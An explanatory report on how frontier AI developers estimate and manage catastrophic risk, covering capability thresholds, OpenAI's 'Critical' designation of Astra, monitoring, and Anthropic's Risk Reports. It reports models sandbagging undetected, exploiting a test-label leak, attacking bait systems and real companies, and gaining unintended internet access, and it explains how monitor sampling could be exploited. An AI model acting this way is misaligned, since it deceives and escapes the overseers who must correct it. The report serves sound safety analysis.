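The estimated risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. The decrease in the other two was partly an artefact of the language models' estimates, which tended to have narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This removed some of the very expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

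Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their calculations leave out how defenders would respond, and treat each step of an attack as either a complete success or a complete failure. The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody has carried out yet. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and an assessor can't estimate the effect of AI by multiplying zero. The results are most useful for locating disagreements. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may not notice that they disagree until one estimates 10 attackers and the other 1,000.

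### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

An event chain describes one scenario, so assessors have to choose which scenarios to analyse. Probabilistic risk assessment, which gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power, is a systematic way to identify scenarios and estimate how likely they are. Engineers trace how combinations of failures could lead to an accident, then calculate its probability from the failure rates of the parts.

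Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the method doesn't carry over directly from power stations to AI. A neural network has no equivalent of a power station's pumps and valves, whose failure rates are known. A model may also behave in new ways in new settings. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

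One version of the assessment begins with a hazard analysis. Assessors consider what hazards each aspect of the system could create, including its capabilities, its domain knowledge, and what its tools and permissions allow it to do. This is meant to keep them from assessing only widely discussed risks. Next, they model risk pathways, working forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms to society, and look for points where a harm could spread or grow.

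They then estimate severity and likelihood for each pathway. To manage uncertainty, they split complicated scenarios into smaller ones, compare them with reference examples, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the decision-maker.

Murray and colleagues summarise the framework's suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

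Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose probability bands, typically covering a factor of ten, because they think precise probabilities would be unjustified where there is little or no history. Using bands is more honest, but multiplying them widens the range. If the three terms lie between 10% and 100%, between 1% and 10%, and between 0.1% and 1%, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

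The estimates go into a matrix with ten levels of risk. This loses some detail, but the bands have numerical limits, so another assessor can check whether a risk belongs in one. The bigger practical difficulty is the number of pathways. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming", and their method covers a smaller, representative set.

### Risk and control indicators

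A developer can't run a panel of experts every time it changes a model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing most of the estimating in advance and turning the results into measurements that staff can check quickly.

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. In aviation, the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues would eventually like a similar figure for AI that combines probability and severity. For now, they suggest setting a maximum probability for a scenario described in words, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

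The developer then uses event chains to derive two thresholds. The risk threshold applies to a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. The control threshold applies to a key control indicator, which is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of malicious requests they block. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

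Suppose a developer will tolerate at most $1 million of damage a year, and experts estimate that a model which solves a certain set of hacking tasks would cause $10 million a year without safeguards. If blocking a share of requests prevents the same share of the damage, the safeguards must block at least 90%. For a stronger model that would cause $50 million, they must block 98%. If the best available safeguards block only 95%, the developer can stay within the tolerance only with models that would cause at most $20 million without safeguards. Campos and colleagues say development must stop if the developer can't reach the required level of control.

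This makes the link between a test result and a safeguard explicit, so outsiders can dispute it. But the $10 million estimate still carries all the uncertainty of the event chain. If the true figure were $100 million, safeguards that blocked 90% would leave ten times the damage the developer had agreed to accept, even though both indicators would look fine. Campos and colleagues also think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation.

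### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of numerical estimates accept that the estimates are poor but say that the alternatives are worse. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of a "significant" increase in harm is very hard to prove wrong, while a forecast of a tenfold increase can be publicly proved wrong, so forecasters can learn from it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The insurance example shows that people can price events with little history, though not that their prices are accurate.

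*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) presents advice from experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, whom the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together in 2025. They recommended estimating the probability and size of a harm wherever modelling is possible. Cyberattacks are a good candidate for modelling because companies already report incidents and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. Where the margin of error would be unacceptably large, assessors should use a set of representative scenarios, with the full harm as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. If that isn't possible either, they should sort systems by capability.

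Caputo and colleagues say that loss of control is hard to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so much, and that damage to fundamental rights seems "inherently qualitative". This concession is somewhat more credible because Campos, Murray and Wisakanto, who co-wrote the memo, each helped design a quantitative method. Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, so that a system near the boundary between two tiers goes in the higher one. The buffer should grow with measurement error and the severity of the risk. A thirtyfold range like the one for the clinics would require a very large buffer.

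A different approach is to rely less on prediction. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) describe this approach in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a guide written with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They distinguish risk, where people can estimate probability and severity, from uncertainty, where they can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, governments may know that AI can help with some cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks to expect. The guide suggests that governments reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to change course as they learn more.

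For the clinics, that would mean making sure they have backups that criminals can't reach. Such backups are valuable whether ten groups attack or a thousand, so nobody has to estimate the number first. They would also help against criminals who use another company's model or no model at all.

But clinics have limited budgets, and to choose between backups, staff training and new software, they need at least a rough idea of how likely and damaging different attacks are. The approach also suits governments better than developers. A government can pay for backups before it knows how dangerous the next model will be. But a developer deciding whether to release that model has little control over how well the clinics have prepared, so it still has to estimate what could happen to those without backups.

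## Testing a model against capability thresholds

Expert panels are slow and have little data on the worst harms. Frontier developers therefore mostly test what a model can do before releasing it, and use the results as a proxy for how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe.

### Why capability stands in for likelihood

Wisakanto and colleagues' formula for misuse multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. A developer can test whether its model would help people make a biological weapon, even though it can't find out how many people want to make one. If the model wouldn't help, the first probability is zero, so the product is zero no matter how many people want to make one. Google reasons this way when it accepts the risk from any model that has reached none of its thresholds.

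Capability is a less reliable guide to risk when a model does have a dangerous ability, because the likelihood of harm then depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well the targets defend themselves. Reaching a threshold is therefore a reason for a developer to start adding safeguards, but it doesn't mean that harm has become likely.

Capability is also a poor guide to accidents such as the child's overdose, which depend on how a model tends to behave.

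### From a threat model to a threshold

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs further assessment or safeguards. To set one, Google's analysts trace the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and look for the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of those paths.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI divides the work of making a known pathogen into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Someone with only a basic technical education is likely to get stuck at several of these stages on a problem that a specialist could solve, such as a laboratory procedure that keeps failing. The threshold is based on help to novices because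 a model becomes dangerous when it can provide the help that a specialist would.

The threshold a model reaches determines which safeguards it needs. Since the danger comes from outsiders who use or steal the model, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before release, and security against theft.

The level above High is "Critical". A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while a Critical model opens a route with no ready precedent, such as a new pathogen that could kill millions. A Critical model needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it. The 2025 framework did not specify those safeguards, but required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked them out.

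### OpenAI's three tiers

In the document that it wrote for regulators in May 2026, OpenAI describes three risk tiers for cyber offence and for CBRN:

| Tier | Cyber offence | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help no better than public sources, or practical help with known methods of attack | Little more than a search engine offers, or a small advantage for experts |
| 2 | Lets small organisations attack on a larger scale, by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon |
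| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological one without human help |

Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Tier 1 covers everything below them, including capabilities that could cause harm. OpenAI's examples include help with coordinated cyber campaigns against several organisations, and step-by-step laboratory guidance with specific parameters. Two models in Tier 1 can therefore differ a great deal. The CBRN tiers cover only chemical and biological weapons, because OpenAI is still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological weapons.

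The descriptions give testers something concrete to look for, but several of the words are vague. Two specialists could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had broken into "many" systems, or whether those systems were "hardened" (given extra defences by their makers).

### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyberattack level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google's assessors therefore have to judge both what the model can do and how much damage its help would lead to.

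Tracked capability levels are lower, and concern harm that is significant but not severe. For CBRN, a model reaches the tracked level if it creates a material risk that people with low to medium resources could carry out an attack that causes this level of harm. The tracked level for misalignment covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then has to reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model.

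Google runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may skip this when releasing to a small group of trusted testers. It repeats the assessment if a later version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier reasoning. Because Google doesn't fully assess every version, a model could reach a critical level between two assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly before each critical level.

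Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would reach the critical level at a score of about 80%, and that models gain up to 15 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 65% would then give Google enough warning. If gains rose to 25 points, Google would have to lower the threshold to 55% or test more often, and its framework allows for both.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually based on safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level and its risks seem acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the tests turned out to be too easy, but the framework doesn't give the scores behind its alert thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether Google changed a threshold for that reason or because models kept reaching it.

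### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. For now, it tests models against this threshold only in AI research. The ability to do AI research is easier to assess and could make every other danger arrive sooner.

One threshold is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as up to five times what the staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that did the same work for $5 billion would meet the threshold. The allowance is sensible because a system that is too expensive to replace staff today may become cheap enough within a year.

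The other is that AI progress doubles in speed, compared with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

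A company can judge whether models could replace its staff before letting them try. It may not be able to see that its rate of progress has doubled until the faster progress has begun, although Anthropic also counts a doubling it expects. OpenAI has a similar pair of tests for its Critical level of self-improvement. The early sign is a research agent better than any human scientist. The late sign is that, for several months in a row, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The late sign is easier to recognise, but by then OpenAI would already have had to control months of very fast progress.

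Google can also use its own records to assess whether a model speeds up AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up that research, so its own rate of progress is good evidence. For weapons, however, it has to assume that attackers may try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model.

### From proxy tests to a judgement

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so its policy relies on written arguments. OpenAI's procedure is more explicit.

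OpenAI starts by choosing proxies, because testing a dangerous ability directly, such as by giving a novice a pathogen, would be unethical. A proxy is a task that is safer to test and should become easier for a model as the dangerous ability grows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria evolve in a laboratory experiment. These viruses don't infect people, but a model that can predict how a virus gets past its host's defences and stays infectious might eventually help someone design a pathogen.

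Next, the testers try to elicit the model's best performance by using its most capable settings and the best available software for giving it tools. They also test a "helpful-only" version, which almost never refuses, because a refusal hides what the model can do. If OpenAI planned to publish the weights, its testers should also train the model further, as an attacker would.

The testers then compare the result with a score that OpenAI set beforehand, called an indicative threshold. For the virus task, the threshold is 9.40, on a scale where lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI based it on a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting it was difficult. Astra scored 13.13 and the helpful-only version 12.58, so neither reached the threshold.

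If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside specialists. The results can be mixed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra scored 57.8% on a test called VCT, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On another test, called WCB, Astra scored 61.6%, lower than the 67.6% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

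The last step is to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can decide either way or ask for more research. It also considers how good the tests were, so a high score doesn't automatically mean the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's top management can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

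### Ruling a threshold out, and ruling it in

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score may not show that it has. For example, a model that can't explain why a laboratory procedure failed can't replace a specialist. But even if it can explain the failure, a novice may lack the practical skill to follow its advice. OpenAI accepts that some of its tests can help to rule a threshold out but can't establish that a model has reached it.

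Even ruling out a dangerous capability requires a test that measures something an attacker really needs, and testers who get the best out of the model. The virus task involves predicting evolution, which someone copying a known pathogen doesn't have to do. Astra's low score is therefore some evidence that it can't help create new pathogens, but almost no evidence that it can't help copy known ones.

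To show that a model has reached a threshold, a developer needs evidence from tests that more closely resemble a real attack. This is easier for cyberattacks than for biology, because a model can attack real software in an isolated test environment without hurting anyone. There is no equivalent test for releasing a pathogen.

Developers add a safety margin because a model's test results show only the least it can do. Someone may later find tools or instructions that let it do more, and by then it may have millions of users. OpenAI has therefore treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

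A margin also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, at a time when AI-assisted attacks were increasing. Still, a developer can later loosen restrictions that prove too strict, but it can't undo a severe attack.

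### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, the company could not rule out that a model called Astra was Critical. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI said it believed Astra had reached that level.

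The evidence came partly from automated tests and partly from attacks on real software. OpenAI ran the first two tests below, a public benchmark and one of its own, and Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran the other two:

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, with four attempts at each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
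| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These results show a large improvement, but a model can be far better than its predecessor without being Critical. The attacks on a real browser and operating system are stronger evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer its research.

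After 29 hours, Astra had chained together previously unknown flaws in the browser and could run its own commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

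OpenAI's definition of Critical can be met in two ways, and this evidence fits the one that requires finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The evidence is weakest on the number of systems, because OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system. Irregular found serious unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

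OpenAI's decision seems right, although a strict reader could argue that Astra had only come close to the threshold. The company would have gained little by waiting for Astra to break a third or fourth well-defended product, and in the meantime it would have treated a model that could take over a current browser as only High.

### The safeguards this triggered

OpenAI began the most urgent safeguards in August, when it still only suspected that Astra was Critical. It encrypted Astra's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet the new rules.

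OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra that involves tools. In the system it described on 18 August, detectors check the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work uses.

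OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. It held back one large training run until 28 August and meanwhile continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

One danger OpenAI had to deal with for the release was malicious users. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol, leaving about one in twelve for the filters and account checks to catch. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

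The other danger was that Astra might attack something on its own initiative. To test for this, OpenAI set extremely hard hacking tasks and surrounded them with security systems as bait, which a model might attack instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added monitors that can stop a customer's task if Astra seems to be exceeding its authority. It judged the remaining risk acceptable and released Astra on 3 September.

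### Whether a new framework has replaced version 2

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, but Astra reached it before the framework was updated.

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, but it appears not to have published a replacement by early December 2026. Its documents for Astra's release still used version 2's definition of Critical. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said a framework to codify such practices was in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls for research, internal use and release. The company's practices have therefore changed faster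 than its central document, and outsiders have to piece together the current rules from several announcements.

### What weakens the tests

A test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. A saturated test can no longer rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, or show how far the model's abilities exceed what the test measures. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used to identify High cyber capability because models had saturated them.

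High scores may also come from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. The attack worked, but it was poor evidence that Astra could devise one for an unfamiliar flaw.

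Sometimes a test gives away part of the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to decide which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct, but the instructions didn't mention this. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from a setting in the test software whose label included the phrase "single_true". With that information, a model could score 20% by guessing, compared with OpenAI's threshold of 30%. Astra scored 0%, so the leak didn't change the conclusion, but OpenAI retired the test.

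Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, underestimating the model. Astra took 29 hours to first break into the browser, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. A developer that underestimates a model may also apply too few safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

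Refusals can distort scores too. SecureBio's figures for Astra exclude questions the model refused to answer. If it refused the most dangerous ones, its score of 57.8% reflects only its knowledge of the rest.

Even an accurate score may not reflect real use. ExploitBench supplies a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, which an attacker looking for unknown flaws wouldn't have. Real attackers also have to avoid detection. Astra's success rate on Irregular's short challenges was 100% for exploiting flaws and simulating network attacks, but only 52% for evading detection. In another biology test, a computer program judged the DNA sequences that Astra designed. OpenAI retired that test as well, because a model could improve its score by copying the program's mistakes without getting better at biology.

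Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave unusually well on a test of how it tends to act. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, although OpenAI has seen such evasion mostly when it asked for it. Six days after the release, the company added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

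This problem gets worse as models improve. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection across many kinds of tests. A model at that tier might be able to hide its capabilities from its testers.

### How developers have responded

The simplest remedy for memorised answers is to write new questions. OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of its ability. Later models can learn these flaws from the internet, so the new test will also become less reliable.

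Under OpenAI's framework, if a model deliberately underperforms, testers should find an elicitation method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. But if the model hides its ability well, testers may not realise they need to do either.

Developers also bring in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. This could help assess things a score can't measure, such as whether the monitors would detect a model that was trying to avoid them.

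Anthropic is preparing for the possibility that AI systems, once they can automate research, will also do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that developers at that stage hold their analyses to very high standards and consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect.

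## Judging the remaining risk and deciding on release

Developers test a model's capabilities with as few restraints as possible, but release it to customers with safeguards on. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to work out how much risk the safeguards remove and then decide whether to accept the rest. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it began issuing in February 2026, describe how it does this in unusual detail.

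### Which safeguards count, and for how much

A safeguard reduces risk only where it is running. Copying doses from the official leaflet cut the pharmacy chatbot's injuries from 2 a month to 0.2. Suppose one customer in ten reaches the chatbot through an old version of the website that skips the leaflet. Those customers suffer 0.2 injuries a month and the others 0.18, so the total is 0.38, nearly double the developer's estimate of 0.2. More tests of the leaflet lookup wouldn't reveal this, because the lookup still works for the customers who get it. The error can be much larger for deliberate misuse, since someone who wants a dangerous answer will look for a route that skips the safeguard.

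Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) lists several safeguards against people using its strongest models to make chemical or biological weapons. Classifiers check each exchange as it happens and block dangerous ones. Staff vet users exempt from the classifiers, look for and fix jailbreaks, and guard the weights against theft. Anthropic tests the classifiers with red teams and bug bounties.

One of Anthropic's main safeguards against sabotage by its own models is monitoring the work they do for staff. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one model reads much of what the company's models write for internal users, and another reads a quarter of the coding exchanges in which a model might take an action with serious effects. A further stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining alarms a week. The filter reduces false alarms by a factor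 of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine alarms.

Anthropic can tolerate missing some bad actions if a misbehaving model would have to make many attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the monitors read a quarter of the relevant exchanges and flag 80% of the bad ones they read, and that the filter then discards half of those flags. A person would see only one bad action in ten, but the chance of seeing at least one in 20 attempts would be 88%. This assumes that the misses are random. A model that had worked out which exchanges the monitors don't read could make all 20 attempts in those.

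By March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. According to Mowshowitz, the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about were more severe. That October, METR also reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring after a similar three-week test.

### Who may accept what is left

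Google accepts the risk from models below its thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, Google's framework calls for a safety case, which has to show that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body has to find the safety case adequate before general release.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group also judges whether the safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the controls OpenAI described in November 2026, a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

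Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the release decision. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. At least 200 employees get the full text of each Risk Report, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These measures give the executives some reason to be careful, but they still work for the company that profits from the release.

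Since none of these rules sets a numerical limit, a lot depends on who applies them and how much time they have. Anthropic now reviews a powerful new model before its own staff start using it. Mowshowitz reports that this review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussions among senior people, and relies largely on tests of earlier versions of the model. That is a weakness if the main danger is sabotage by the model inside the company, because its best opportunities for sabotage come before the fuller review. Anthropic reduced this danger for one recent model by at first letting staff use it only where controls were stronger.

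A developer can also make a risk acceptable by rewording the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be AI that can "significantly help" people trying to make them. In May 2026 Anthropic changed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording follows the threat model more closely, which may well be true, since scarce expertise is the main barrier in that threat model. Mowshowitz considers the change reasonable for the main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to a weapon. He now expects developers to revise a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous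 model as if it had crossed one. If he is right, outsiders can predict what a company will do better from its executives' judgement than from its thresholds.

### What a safety case has to contain

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. The pharmacy might claim that its chatbot will cause no more than one hospital admission a year if only adults use it and only for non-prescription medicines. The pharmacy then gives reasons to believe the claim, for example that the chatbot copies doses from the leaflet and sends questions about children to a pharmacist. Each reason needs its own evidence. The case should also state its assumptions, for instance that customers give the patient's true age, and what would make the pharmacy withdraw the claim.

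When the case is set out this way, a reviewer who learns that the chatbot fails to recognise one in five questions about a child can trace how that failure affects whether the limit of one admission a year is met.

Frontier developers are only starting to write safety cases. OpenAI proposed writing them for training runs in September 2026. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report is structured much like a safety case, with numbered claims that support one another, although Anthropic doesn't call its Risk Reports safety cases.

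### What Anthropic requires of a Risk Report

A Risk Report covers all the models that Anthropic offers to the public, plus any internal ones that pose significantly more risk of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic's policy requires the company to describe:

- what the models can do and how they tend to behave
- which safeguards are in place and how well they work
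- how much absolute risk remains after counting them
- whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards meet the standard Anthropic recommends for the whole industry

Anthropic must then give an overall rating and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also has to disclose where its practice departed from what it had described in its previous report. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model.

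An outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and they assess whether the company has given enough information, reasoned well and redacted reasonably. The Trust can also demand a review, but it had not done so when the August report came out. METR nevertheless published reviews of two of the report's sections, the one on misalignment in October and the one on automated research in November.

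### How the August 2026 report breaks down misalignment

The August report runs to 186 pages and describes Anthropic's position as of 15 July. It covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among them. The most capable model in the report is one Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company intends to keep the model for internal use.

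Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. This definition excludes honest mistakes, so it is narrower than the one in the February report, which included models that did damage inadvertently. A model that carelessly corrupts a safety experiment could do as much harm as one that does so on purpose, and Mowshowitz argues that most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in was incidental harm of this kind.

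To narrow the problem, Anthropic focuses on eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might put less than full effort into safety research or actively undermine it. It might plant flaws in code, or poison training data, to help later misaligned models. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running secretly inside Anthropic. It might also interfere with research at other AI companies or with decisions in major governments.

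Anthropic then divides the misalignment that could arise through these pathways without anyone intending it. Some is known. The rest is unknown, and is either pervasive, meaning that it would show up across many situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it would appear only in some. The risk from each part is a product:

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards miss

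| Part | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, when combined with harm | See previous column | Low |

Splitting the risk this way makes it easier to find weak points in the argument. One is that the factors depend on one another. Severe misalignment can be pervasive and still unknown only if Anthropic's tests and monitors have already failed to detect it, so those monitors give little reason to expect that the resulting harm would be mitigated. Mowshowitz makes this objection, and it seems right. Anthropic claims only that such harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, and relies mainly on the misalignment being very improbable.

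Most of the claims in the table depend on another, that the models probably can't undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If they can't, then the fact that staff haven't seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. Anthropic supports the claim with tests in which models reason poorly unless they write their thoughts down, and are bad at disguising their actions. But a model with strong covert abilities might also hide them in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too.

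To cover what the table leaves out, Anthropic also argues that the eight pathways are sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, partly because anyone who engineered it would have little motive to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz points out that a person could introduce a flaw for a lesser purpose and still cause a catastrophe.

### Why the rating rose

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In August, it rated the risk from misalignment low and, according to Axios, cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

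Some of those incidents were Anthropic's own. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) covers the company's disclosure at the end of July. Mowshowitz adds that models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, and that it raised the rating because it had become less certain. This explanation probably understates what the incidents showed. One of the main claims behind the rating is that staff would notice a model misbehaving and stop it. In this evaluation, models attacked real companies and nobody noticed at the time. The incidents are evidence against the claim, though they don't refute it, because the monitoring of staff use is a different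 system from the controls on an evaluation.

As Mowshowitz notes, a total risk rating of "very low" is also inconsistent with Anthropic's rating of "low" for engineered misalignment alone, because the total risk can't be lower than any of its parts.

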